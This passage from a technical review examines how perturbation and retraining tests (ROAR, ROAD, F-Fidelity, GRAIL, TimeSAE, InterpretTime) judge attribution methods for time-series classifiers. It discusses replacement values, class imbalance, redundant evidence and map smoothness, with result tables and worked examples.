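Baer and colleagues looked for this class problem in a ResNet and an InceptionTime network that they trained on each of four UCR datasets. FordA and FordB are engine recordings, Wafer comes from semiconductor manufacturing, and ElectricDevices has seven classes of household appliance. They explained 300 test series per class with the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP and occlusion. They then overwrote each series in steps of 2 per cent, up to half its length, from both ends of the ranking. Besides the six replacements in the table above, they tried nine constants from -2 to 2.

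The results for InceptionTime on Wafer show how much depends on the replacement. The table gives average degradation scores.

| Attribution method | Zero | Local mean | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Sign flip | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | -0.01 | -0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.08 | 0.05 | -0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
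| GradientSHAP | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Occlusion | 0.28 | 0.06 | -0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Occlusion has the highest score of the five methods (0.278) when zeros replace the original values and the lowest (-0.204) when Gaussian noise does. On the usual reading of the score, the same explanations of the same network are clearly right in the first test and have the order of importance backwards in the second. Both scores come from the revised version of the paper, so the revision did not remove the reversal.

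A reversal of this kind can happen even when the explanation is correct. In a linear model, replacing a point's value $x_t$ with $r$ lowers the output by $w_t(x_t - r)$, where $w_t$ is the point's weight. Suppose two points have weights 3 and 1 and values 0 and 2. Replacing each value with 0 lowers the output by 0 for the first point and 2 for the second, so the second matters more. Replacing each with -2 lowers it by 6 and 4, so the first matters more. An occlusion method that uses zeros would rank the second point first and fail a test that uses -2, even though it computed the effect of writing zeros exactly. The replacement value is part of the definition of importance, so an explanation and a test that use different values measure different quantities.

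The best replacement also varies with the data and the network, so researchers can't assume that a replacement tested on one network will suit another. On the engine recordings, zero and the local mean gave almost identical scores, probably because these signals oscillate around zero. On Wafer, occlusion did much better with zeros than with local means for InceptionTime, but better with local means for ResNet (0.33, compared with 0.14 for zeros).

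### Scores by class

To measure the class problem, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average degradation score $\overline{DS}$:

$$DS_c = \overline{DS} - \alpha\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\overline{DS}_i - \overline{DS}_j\right|$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $\overline{DS}_i$ is the average score for class $i$, and $\alpha$, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. With two classes of equal size, the average is half the sum of the class scores and the penalty is half their difference, so the adjusted score is the lower class score. In the four-point example, replacing the removed values with zero gives class scores of 0.57 and 0, an average of about 0.29, and an adjusted score of 0.

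The next table shows the highest average score any method achieved on each dataset. Occlusion achieved all four of these scores. The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes equally large classes, which is roughly true because 300 series were sampled per class. This calculation does not apply to ElectricDevices, which has more than two classes.

| Dataset and network | Replacement | Average score | Adjusted score | Implied score of the better class |
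|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, InceptionTime | Zero | 0.205 | -0.001 | 0.41 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | Gaussian noise | 0.182 | 0.026 | 0.34 |
| Wafer, ResNet | Local mean | 0.329 | 0.038 | 0.62 |
| ElectricDevices, InceptionTime | Local mean | 0.290 | 0.229 | |

On the three two-class datasets, nearly all of the success came from one class. Success was more even across classes on ElectricDevices, but Baer and colleagues warn that averaging over many pairs of classes may hide large differences between some of them.

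The same arithmetic helps explain the reversal on Wafer. With zeros, occlusion's adjusted score was 0.016, which implies class scores of about 0.02 and 0.54. With Gaussian noise it was -0.419, which implies about -0.42 and 0.01. Each replacement therefore gave a score far from zero for one class and close to zero for the other. About 89 per cent of Wafer's test series belong to a single class, so with zeros, sampling series in their natural proportions would give an average of about 0.48 or 0.07, depending on which class scored higher.

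The constants had equally uneven effects. On the engine recordings, a constant of 0.5 often gave the best adjusted scores, slightly better than those from the usual zero. Negative constants tended to give negative adjusted scores. For occlusion on Wafer with InceptionTime, the adjusted score was -0.42 when Baer and colleagues replaced the removed values with -1.5, but 0.06 when they used 1.

Their explanation is that networks learn to associate certain values with certain classes. Replacing important points with such a value may then strengthen the original prediction instead of weakening it. This would account for the pattern, but they inferred it from the scores and did not examine what the networks had learned. They also tested only four datasets and two architectures. A follow-up examines the question on synthetic data, where the location of the evidence is known.

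A low score for one class may also accurately reflect the network. A network trained to detect faults may output "no fault" whenever it detects none, so no particular moment supports that answer. For example, a faithful explanation of the all-zero series still gets 0, and the adjusted score would count this against the attribution method. The adjusted score is therefore more useful as a warning that the test has not worked for every class than as a measure of explanation quality. Baer and colleagues suggest using several replacements on each series, chosen to push the prediction towards different classes, to find out whether the test missed evidence for a class.

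### Series that never change class

Schlegel and Keim tested 16 replacements on small convolutional networks, using explanations of the training series. Nine of the replacements changed only the selected points, and seven changed stretches a tenth of the series long. They counted the series whose predicted class changed at any cut-off as they lowered it from the 99th to the 25th percentile. Baer and colleagues report a ceiling of about 60 per cent for most datasets, but the published counts fit that ceiling on only one of the three datasets.

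| | FordA | FordB | ElectricDevices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series tested | 3,601 | 3,636 | 8,926 |
| Most that changed class, any method and replacement | 2,088 | 3,472 | 8,906 |
| Share that never changed in that case | 42% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Share that never changed with zeros at single points, by method | 44–52% | 51–56% | 2–41% |

Replacing individual time points with zeros changed the predicted class of exactly 1,777 FordB series for six of the seven attribution methods, and of between 1,743 and 1,746 FordA series for six of the seven. Methods that rank time points differently should not produce such similar totals if the ranking determines the result. Class size is a more likely explanation. According to the class shares that Baer and colleagues list, the smaller class has about 1,774 training series in FordB and 1,754 in FordA. The replacement may therefore have sent nearly every series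 to the same class, so that only predictions for series from the other class could change. If so, the count mostly measured how many series were in that other class.

Schlegel and Keim's interpretation of the FordB network is consistent with this. They suspect that the network learned to recognise one class by values in a certain range and assigned everything else to the other, which would make it more like an outlier detector than a classifier.

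With KernelSHAP's rankings, replacing whole stretches with zeros changed the predicted class of 3,472 FordB series, compared with 1,777 when zeros replaced single points. But the class usually changed only after a large part of the series had been overwritten, which is weak evidence that the highest-ranked points were the important ones. On FordA, the most effective replacement was a stretch of deliberately extreme low values, which Schlegel and Keim liken to an adversarial attack from outside the data's distribution. It changes the network's predictions without revealing much about how the network handles real recordings.

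The leading method changed with the replacement here as well. On FordA, occlusion came first when single points were replaced with zeros, changing 2,029 series. It came last when stretches were replaced with extreme low values, changing 1,639, and the gradient-based Saliency method came first. Schlegel and Keim conclude that researchers should use several replacements and combine the results. They did not include a random ranking as a control.

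### Averaging over replacements and networks

*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* (Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024) presents AMEE, a framework that relies on aggregation. According to Baer and colleagues, it recommends explanation methods based on their aggregate loss of accuracy across perturbed samples. Serramazza and colleagues likewise averaged over several replacements when they extended InterpretTime. Averaging over replacements prevents one unlucky choice from deciding the result, and averaging over classifiers does the same for the quirks of one network.

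The drawback of averaging is that the result depends on which replacements are included. In the Wafer results for InceptionTime, occlusion has the highest average over all six replacements, at 0.10, and GradientSHAP is second at 0.07. With only zero, the local mean and Gaussian noise, GradientSHAP would have led with 0.10, and occlusion would have had 0.04. Both selections are reasonable. Four of the six replacements favour occlusion, so adding more of the same kind would tilt the average further towards it.

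Averaging scores because they differ between replacements can also hide how much they differ. Occlusion's average of 0.10 includes scores of 0.28 and -0.20, but a reader who sees only the average might think occlusion did modestly well under every replacement. The full range can be reported without running more tests.

Averaging over classifiers can show that a method tends to do well on many networks, which helps someone choosing a method for a new project. But a hospital that has already deployed a network needs to know whether the explanations of that network are faithful, and the method's success on five other networks is only indirect evidence.

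### Regenerating the missing region

Menadjiev and colleagues generate a plausible replacement rather than choosing from a list of fixed values. Their method, GRAIL, divides a series into regions that an expert would recognise. In a recording of a heartbeat, these include the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave. An encoder describes each region by a few features, such as its level, trend and peak. To remove a feature, GRAIL draws a new value for it from a reference group of series. A Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, then generates a new shape for the region that fits the features and joins the signal on either side.

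GRAIL uses these regenerated series to compute explanations as well as to test them. It gives each feature an Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for features that belong to groups, and adds up the values within a region. The test measures the rank correlation between the importance an explanation assigns to each part and the change in the network's output when that part is removed. Menadjiev and colleagues ran the test once with regenerated regions and once with a simpler replacement that isn't designed to be realistic. All the networks were InceptionTime classifiers.

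| Dataset | GRAIL, regenerated | GRAIL, simple | KernelSHAP, regenerated | KernelSHAP, simple | Integrated Gradients, regenerated | Integrated Gradients, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.872 | -0.184 | -0.227 | 0.491 | -0.288 | 0.568 |
| Heartbeats | 0.828 | 0.374 | 0.662 | 0.478 | 0.518 | 0.426 |
| FordA | 0.864 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.077 | 0.311 |
| Wafer | 0.542 | -0.079 | 0.090 | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.081 |

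On the synthetic data, GRAIL scores far above the other two methods when the test regenerates regions, and far below them when it does not. Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching to the test", because each test favours explanations computed with a similar kind of removal. They report both results for that reason.

They also claim that GRAIL still wins on real data under the simpler replacement, but their figures do not support this. In that test, eight of the twelve other methods scored higher than GRAIL on the heartbeats, and all twelve did on FordA. The comparison covered 100 heartbeats and only 24 series each from FordA and Wafer. The figures do support the claim that GRAIL's explanations describe how the network responds to GRAIL's own regenerated series. This may be the more relevant response if those series resemble real ones, as they are meant to.

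Regeneration is also slow. GRAIL takes 17.9 seconds to explain one heartbeat, so explaining a full day's recording of about 100,000 beats one after another would take three weeks. A version that trains a second network to predict the explanations is about a thousand times faster. On the heartbeats, its correlation under regeneration was 0.556, compared with 0.872 for the full method.

### Switching off learned components

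In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) avoid overwriting time points. They train a sparse autoencoder, in which an encoder converts a series into a long list of component activations and a decoder rebuilds the series from that list. Training pushes most activations to zero for any given series. Unlike a time point, a component therefore has a natural "off" value, because its activation is ordinarily zero when it plays no part in the series.

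To test an explanation, the researcher sets the components it marks as relevant to zero, decodes the remaining ones into a new series $\tilde{x}^-$ and computes

$$\mathcal{F}_x = \left\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde{x}^-)\right\rVert_2^2.$$

A higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation. Oublal and colleagues compared eleven methods on five combinations of dataset and network. TimeSAE scored highest on three of them, and CounTS, an earlier method, on the other two. The networks were a Transformer classifier and two forecasting models, PatchTS and DLinear, so the comparison does not show how the test behaves on recurrent or convolutional networks.

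Switching off a component can produce a combination of components that never occurs in the training data. Oublal and colleagues address this during training by mixing components from different series, decoding the mixture, encoding the result again and penalising any difference from the original mixture. When they left out this penalty, the faithfulness score fell from 2.12 to 1.61. The penalty encourages the encoder and decoder to be consistent, but they could be consistent even when the decoded series is one that no sensor would record.

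### Errors that come from the generator

When a learned model generates the replacement values, the test result also depends on that model, and its errors can be mistaken for properties of the explanation. The TimeSAE score can have this problem because it compares the network's output on the original series with its output on a decoded one. Suppose the output is 0.90 for the original, 0.60 for a reconstruction with every component intact, and 0.55 after the relevant components are switched off. The score is (0.90 − 0.55)², or about 0.12. But switching off the components lowered the output by only 0.05, so measuring from the full reconstruction would give a score of 0.0025.

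Oublal and colleagues train the autoencoder to keep the network's output on the reconstruction close to its output on the original, which should limit this error. When they dropped that requirement, the faithfulness score fell to 1.31. The score should probably have risen if decoding errors were the main source of high scores, so the result counts against the most serious version of the objection. It does not measure how much the decoder contributes to any particular score.

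The faithfulness score also seems insensitive to a poor fit between the autoencoder and the data. When Oublal and colleagues trained TimeSAE on one set of electricity data and tested it on another, one measure of how far its decoded series lay from real data rose from 0.016 to 0.089, while the faithfulness score only fell from 2.12 to 2.09. The explanations may have been nearly as good on the new data, but a high score does not guarantee that the decoded series are realistic.

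Menadjiev and colleagues tested directly whether their generator's uncertainty is accurate. If it is, the generator's predicted ranges should match the real values. For example, a tenth of real values should fall in the lowest tenth of the predicted range, and half should fall below the predicted median. The largest gap between the expected and actual shares ranged from 23 to 40 percentage points. This miscalibration occurred on the datasets where GRAIL's explanations scored best. They conclude that a good faithfulness score is weaker evidence of a good generator than it appears.

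Assumptions about the shape of the signal also affect the score. GRAIL's default generator produces very smooth curves. On FordA, allowing rougher curves lowered GRAIL's score from 0.864 to 0.790. The rougher curves might be more realistic for engine noise, in which case the less realistic generator would have the higher score.

A generator's accuracy can even make a correct explanation fail the test. In the earlier dataset, time points 40 and 90 always have the same value, and the network uses only point 40. If a researcher removes point 40 and a generator fills the gap using the rest of the series, the generator copies the value from point 90. The network's output doesn't change, and the test wrongly counts this against an explanation that marks point 40. By default, GRAIL mostly avoids this problem by drawing missing features the way interventional Shapley values do, so it shares their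 risk of creating unrealistic combinations.

The choice of reference group can also reintroduce the class problem. By default, GRAIL draws missing features from normal series, so that an explanation describes how a heartbeat differs from normal. Regenerating part of an abnormal heartbeat then removes the abnormality, whereas regenerating part of a normal one replaces that part with something similar. Menadjiev and colleagues found that changing the reference group hardly affected their average faithfulness scores, but an average over all series can hide a difference between classes, as it did on Wafer.

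Researchers can detect some of these errors with simple controls. They can run the network on a full reconstruction, with nothing removed, and measure changes from that output. They can also score random rankings with the same generator and use those scores as a baseline. Repeating the test with a second generator would show whether the order of the methods depends on the choice of generator. None of these controls would reliably detect when a generator puts the removed evidence back, because its series are realistic and a second good generator would put the same evidence back.

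## Retraining or fine-tuning on perturbed data

Any value used to replace removed inputs can confuse a network that was not trained on data with such replacements. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed training a new network on data that includes them, a procedure they called remove and retrain (ROAR). Other researchers have since replaced full retraining with a shorter round of fine-tuning on the original network. Both methods test a network that differs slightly from the one the attribution explains.

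### How remove and retrain works

ROAR requires an explanation of every training example as well as every test example. The researcher then follows five steps:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for each example in both sets.
2. In each example, overwrite the top-ranked share of the input, such as 10 per cent, with an average value.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training set, starting from random weights.
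4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
5. Repeat with larger shares, such as 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent.

A faster drop in accuracy is supposed to indicate a better attribution. Retrained networks vary by chance, so Hooker and colleagues trained five for each condition. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, which required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 networks.

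Retraining on perturbed data is meant to address the objection that a perturbation test may only measure how a network reacts to unfamiliar inputs. When a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were overwritten, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. Networks trained on photographs with the same share of pixels overwritten reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information was still there, so the original network's drop in accuracy is weak evidence of which pixels mattered.

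Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features and a known answer:

$$x_i = 0.1\,a_i z + d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$, and the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. The weight $a_i$ is nonzero only for the first four features, so only these carry information about the label. The random number $\eta$ adds noise to all sixteen features in the proportions $d_i$, and $\epsilon$ adds a little more. They fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until all twelve were gone.

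The formula suggests another explanation for the drop in accuracy without retraining. The uninformative features contain the same noise $\eta$ as the informative ones, so a least-squares model gives them weight to cancel that noise. The model relies on these features, so accuracy falls when they are overwritten and the noise is no longer cancelled. A retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features instead. ROAR therefore identified the features that carry the label, but the ranking that scored poorly under ROAR still partly reflected what the original model used.

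### When the data contain the answer twice

The same difference between the data and the model can make a correct explanation fail. In the earlier dataset, time points 40 and 90 always share a value that determines the label. Suppose the original network uses only point 40, and the explanation correctly identifies it. If a researcher overwrites point 40 and trains a new network, that network learns to use point 90 and still classifies every series correctly. Overwriting a point of noise would give the same result, so the correct explanation scores no better than one that selects noise.

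Removing more points does not fix the problem. The correct explanation gives every point except 40 a score of zero. If the researcher overwrites ten points per series and breaks ties at random, point 90 disappears from only one series in eleven, and accuracy falls to about 95 per cent. An explanation that splits the credit equally between points 40 and 90 removes both from every series, so accuracy falls to 50 per cent. The test therefore scores this explanation much higher, although the original network never used point 90.

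Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy might not fall until every copy of the evidence has been removed. They expected a sharp drop at some level of removal to reveal such redundancy, but the drop would not show which copy the network had read. They also advised masking any inputs the model is known to ignore before retraining. In the example, masking point 90 first would solve the problem, but the researcher would already need to know that the network ignores it, which is part of what the explanation is supposed to establish.

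They considered this precaution unnecessary for deep networks, which allow every input to contribute to a prediction. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, pointing out that standard machine learning theory does not guarantee that a trained network uses all the relevant features, or uses them in proportion to their true importance.

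A recursive version of ROAR handles the two-point case better. For models that select only some features, Hooker and colleagues recommended recomputing the explanation after each round of retraining. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2022) applied this procedure to text models, including recurrent ones, by masking the words with the highest scores, retraining, explaining the new model and masking more words. In the two-point example, the first round removes point 40. The new network relies on point 90, its explanation marks that point, and the second round lowers accuracy to 50 per cent. However, the second explanation describes a second network. The final score therefore evaluates an attribution method applied to a chain of networks, and a method that ignored the networks and marked whatever predicts the label would score just as well.

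The defence of ROAR is that a fall in accuracy is informative, even though the absence of one is not. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops more than it does for a random ranking, the original network very probably used the removed inputs. This argument is reasonable when each piece of evidence occurs only once, because a network that performs well must have found it. It is less convincing for repetitive recordings, such as those of heartbeats or machines.

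### Results that were worse than random

When Hooker and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the pixels, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random ranking on all three photograph collections. SmoothGrad also did worse than random on the food and bird collections. Two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

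The table gives the retrained networks' percentage accuracy on food photographs when only a tenth of the pixels remain. Networks trained on the unaltered photographs reached 84.54 per cent. The Sobel filter marks edges without using a model.

| Ranking | Only the lowest-ranked tenth left (lower is better) | Only the highest-ranked tenth left (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.37 | 68.13 |
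| Sobel edge filter | 69.58 | 69.08 |
| Gradient | 78.36 | 78.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.87 | 82.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.14 | 83.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.34 | 73.05 |

The gradient and Integrated Gradients look worse than a random ranking in the first column, which ROAR uses, but much better than random in the second. An uninformative ranking should give about 68 per cent accuracy in both columns, as the random one does. The gradient gives about 78 per cent in both, so the pixels at the top and bottom of its ranking are both unusually informative.

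### Negative scores that stay behind

Cai and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to the signs of the scores. ROAR removes the points with the highest scores first, so it removes those with large negative scores last, even though they may be among the most informative in the series. Hooker and colleagues found some support for this explanation. When they squared the scores, which ranks points by the size of their scores alone, the three basic methods did slightly better than random. This improvement was far smaller than the one from SmoothGrad-Squared, so signs can't explain the whole pattern.

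Removing a pattern from one class can even make that pattern more useful to the new network. Suppose a certain wave occurs in 60 of 100 recordings of class B and 40 of 100 recordings of class A. A classifier that uses only the wave is right 60 per cent of the time. ROAR removes the wave from class B, because its score there is positive, but leaves it in class A, where its score is negative. Only class A recordings now contain the wave, so the new network can be right 70 per cent of the time by predicting A when the wave is present and B when it is absent.

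Cai and colleagues prove that the information increases under certain conditions, but not every two-class task meets them. If the wave occurs in only 20 recordings of class A, the same procedure lowers the accuracy from 70 to 60 per cent.

A point can also get a negative attribution score while supporting the predicted class. Suppose a network's raw scores for classes A and B are 2 and 0 without one heartbeat, and the heartbeat adds 1 to A and 3 to B. Both raw scores are then 3, and the probability of A drops from 0.88 to 0.50. An attribution that correctly explains the probability gives the heartbeat a negative score, even though the heartbeat raised the raw score for A.

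Cai and colleagues' remedies include ranking inputs by absolute value, and keeping the highest-ranked inputs while overwriting the rest before retraining. On a set of object photographs with 90 per cent of the pixels overwritten, Integrated Gradients gave 60.7 per cent accuracy under ROAR, close to the 60.2 per cent for a random ranking. When Cai and colleagues kept the top tenth of pixels instead, it gave 72.0 per cent. Hooker and colleagues had already tried keeping the highest-ranked inputs and called it a poor way to distinguish methods. Cai and colleagues reply that this comparison mixed signed scores with squared ones, which made ROAR look better at distinguishing methods than it is.

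Part of their case for the new versions is that these rank Integrated Gradients above SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, as theory predicts. This is weak support, because a test should help decide whether such theory guarantees faithful explanations. Integrated Gradients also has an advantage because its baseline matches the replacement value. However, on a Transformer for images, it scored hardly better than random under the two fastest versions.

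### When the gaps reveal the class

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the gaps left by overwriting. Suppose each series is 100 points of noise with a bump, at points 21 to 30 in class A and at points 71 to 80 in class B. A correct attribution marks the bump that produced the prediction. Overwriting the bump with the average leaves a flat stretch in the same place, which is easy to detect in a noisy signal. The new network learns that an early flat stretch means A and a late one means B, and its accuracy stays at 100 per cent.

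If an attribution marked both places in every series, the test would remove both bumps and leave identical gaps. Accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, so this less specific attribution would score much better. Another attribution could mark the first point whenever the original network predicts A and the last point whenever it predicts B. It would identify no evidence, but the new network could infer the original network's prediction from the position of the gap.

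Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) identified this leakage in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. The pattern of removals can hold enough information about the class to affect the result, as Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) report in *F-Fidelity*. To reduce this confounding, Rong and colleagues proposed a variant called remove and debias (ROAD), which changes how the values are removed.

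Using the same gaps for every class prevents the leak. Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021) effectively did this in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, when they applied ROAR to recordings of brain activity. They recorded 88 people, 40 of them autistic, who each looked at 48 faces showing happiness, sadness, anger or fear. For each person, they trained a convolutional network to identify the emotion in the photograph from 30 channels of 752 time points. They averaged the attributions over the four emotions and used the average to choose which points to remove, so the position of a gap could not reveal the emotion. The drawback is that the test assessed only an average map, not the explanation of any single recording.

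SmoothGrad differed significantly from a random ranking at 70 and 90 per cent removal, while SmoothGrad-Squared did so only at 20 per cent. Mayor-Torres and colleagues also removed slices of 47 consecutive points on one channel, ranked by the attribution. For SmoothGrad at the two highest removal levels, removing slices lowered accuracy more than removing individual points, in both autistic and non-autistic participants. For PatternNet, a method that tries to separate signal from noise, removing individual points lowered accuracy more at 70 per cent. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the shape of the removed region as well as its position.

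### Why blurred maps score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, examine the effect of shape with the data processing inequality. According to this theorem, processing a message cannot add information about its source. Let $Z$ stand for the model and the explanation method, $A$ for the attribution map of an input $X$, and $\tilde A$ for a version of the map that someone has altered without consulting the model or the data. Then

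$$I(Z; \tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the map reduces uncertainty about $Z$ for a given input. If ROAR measured how much a map reveals about the model, such an alteration should not be able to improve the score.

Song and colleagues construct a case in which maps with less information about $Z$ get a better ROAR score. An input has two independent features, and the label equals the first. The original map marks the first feature as important half the time and the second the other half, depending on $Z$. If ROAR removes the marked feature, the retrained accuracy is 50 per cent when that is the first and 100 per cent when it is the second, an average of 75. If every map instead marks the first feature, the maps contain no information about $Z$, but accuracy is always 50 per cent, which is a better ROAR score.

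They then looked for the effect in real image networks, using nine attribution and baseline maps, three datasets and three levels of removal. Blurring the maps with a Gaussian filter lowered the average accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of the 81 comparisons. A filter that spreads the highest local value to its neighbours improved the score in 74. ROAD was no more resistant, as the two filters improved its score in 78 and 76 comparisons respectively.

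The shape of the removed region affects accuracy after retraining, even when the pixel ranking is uninformative. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left 71 per cent accuracy, but removing one random rectangle of the same total area left 28 per cent. At 90 per cent removal, the figures were 62 and 5 per cent. The retrained network can guess an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not one in the middle of a large gap. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while other methods scattered their removals. These two methods may therefore seem better partly because of the shape of their maps.

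Across the attribution methods, the average jaggedness of the maps accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in retrained accuracy. Song and colleagues measured jaggedness by total variation, which in a time series would be the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring scores. They recommend reporting it alongside ROAR. Their experiments covered only images, but a smooth temperature curve should show the same effect, because drawing a straight line between the remaining neighbours can restore a single missing reading but may miss a peak that was removed whole. Random blocks of the same length as those the attribution removes would be a fairer control than random points.

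The theorem concerns the amount of information in a map, so it does not show that blurred explanations are worse. A map reversed in time, for example, contains exactly as much information as the original. Blurring a noisy map might even bring it closer to the truth. Song and colleagues do not want researchers to abandon ROAR, but their results rule out treating a better score alone as evidence that a map reveals more about the model.

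### Fine-tuning the original network

A researcher can fine-tune the original network so that it adapts to the perturbed inputs, instead of retraining from random weights. Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked inputs, overwriting the others and fine-tuning on part of the training data. The fastest version adjusts only the final classification layer. With 10 per cent of the data and 10 per cent of the training passes, this is about a hundred times faster than full retraining.

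Freezing the other layers also helps with the two-point example if nothing in the earlier layers responds to point 90, because the final layer then cannot learn to use it. Removing point 40 lowers accuracy to 50 per cent, and the correct explanation passes. But if the earlier layers pass on the value at point 90 and the final layer had been ignoring it, the final layer can learn to use it during fine-tuning, and the explanation fails again.

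However, the frozen layers have still not been trained on inputs with gaps. When Cai and colleagues removed the top-ranked 90 per cent of pixels from small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 19 per cent for a random ranking and about 20 per cent for each of the three attribution methods, so the test could not separate good rankings from bad ones at that level of removal. Letting more of the network adapt reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it also makes the network less like the one that the attribution explains.

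### Fine-tuning on random gaps

F-Fidelity, by Zheng and colleagues, also starts from the original network but fine-tunes it on data with randomly placed gaps. The gap positions do not depend on any explanation, so the network cannot learn to predict the class from them. The same fine-tuned network can be used to evaluate every attribution method, whereas ROAR requires new networks for each.

To keep the test inputs similar to those in fine-tuning, Zheng and colleagues limit how much they remove. If fine-tuning removes at most a share $\beta$ of the $T$ input values and the explanation marks the top $s$, the test removes a random share of the marked values equal to

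$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta T}{s}\right).$$

For example, suppose a series has 600 time points, 300 of them marked, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha_{\text{orig}} = 0.5$. Then $\alpha^+$ is 0.2, so the researcher removes 60 of the 300 marked points. The score is the average loss of accuracy over many random selections. The researcher computes a second score by removing unmarked points in the same way, and this score should be low.

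The method was tested with an LSTM on two time-series datasets. PAM contains recordings of eight human activities from 17 sensors over 600 time steps, and Boiler contains 20 measurements over 36 steps for detecting mechanical faults. For each dataset, six explanations were produced by adding increasing amounts of random noise to Integrated Gradients. Explanations with more noise were assumed to be worse, and each test was evaluated on how well it recovered that order at removal levels from 5 to 95 per cent.

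In the table, 1 means perfect agreement with the assumed order. The PAM columns average the correlations computed at each level, while the Boiler columns combine the levels before computing the correlation. R-Fidelity similarly removes random parts of the explanation but does not fine-tune the network.

| Test | PAM, marked points removed | PAM, unmarked points removed | Boiler, marked points removed | Boiler, unmarked points removed |
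|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| ROAR | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

On PAM, removing only random parts of the explanation was enough, and fine-tuning added no visible benefit. On Boiler, fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.86 when the researchers removed unmarked points. When they combined the levels on PAM, all four tests recovered the order perfectly.

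On two text datasets, removing words reduced an LSTM's accuracy so little that the ordinary perturbation test was already almost perfect. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest first measuring a network's accuracy when inputs are randomly removed, and using the simpler, ordinary test if accuracy barely falls.

Recovering the order of the noise is easier than identifying a faithful explanation. Nobody knows how faithful the initial Integrated Gradients maps were. Noise also makes a map more jagged, so a test that gave smooth maps higher scores could recover the order without measuring faithfulness.

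F-Fidelity may also help choose how many points to mark, provided the ranking is already correct. Suppose 20 of 100 points are equally decisive, the rest matter much less, and the test removes half of the marked points at random, up to a maximum of ten. Marking ten points removes five decisive ones, and marking 20 removes ten. Marking 40 also removes ten points, but on average only five of them are decisive, so the score peaks at 20. Zheng and colleagues prove a general version of this result for explanations based on exact Shapley values. A peak cannot by itself validate an explanation, because the proof assumes that the ranking is correct.

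The fine-tuned copy can also come to rely on different evidence. In the two-point example, the original network is no better than chance when point 40 is missing. Fine-tuning on random gaps rewards the copy for using point 90 in those cases. Once it does, removing point 40 no longer affects its accuracy, and the correct explanation fails the test, as it did under ROAR. Comparing the two networks' outputs on complete series would not reveal the change, because points 40 and 90 always have the same value there.

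Fine-tuning can be defended on the grounds that the copy starts with the original weights and may need only small adjustments to cope with gaps, whereas a network retrained from scratch has no such connection to the original. This defence is weaker the more the copy's behaviour differs from the original's. Researchers could examine the difference by changing one time point at a time and comparing the two networks' responses. Some of the changed inputs would be unfamiliar to the original network, so the comparison would not completely avoid the problem of testing a network on unfamiliar data.

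### Training with gaps from the start

Turbé and colleagues (2023, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) avoid training a second network. In their framework, InterpretTime, researchers add random perturbations to the training data before training, then explain and test the same network. If that network learns to use point 90 as a backup, a faithful explanation should reflect this.

Training on data with gaps means that people choose a network partly to suit the test, and it can lower accuracy, as it did for some of Papadeas and colleagues' classifiers. It also doesn't help anyone check the explanations of a network already in use, unless they are willing to replace that network with one trained this way.

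## How recurrent and convolutional networks affect the tests

Researchers designed the randomisation and perturbation tests for image classifiers, where every pixel passes through about the same number of layers before the output. In a recurrent network, the first measurement passes through many more steps than the last. One-dimensional convolutional networks are closer to image classifiers, but their filters can respond strongly to abrupt jumps that a perturbation creates. The same test score can therefore mean different things for a recurrent and a convolutional network trained on the same series.

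### Gradients that fade with time

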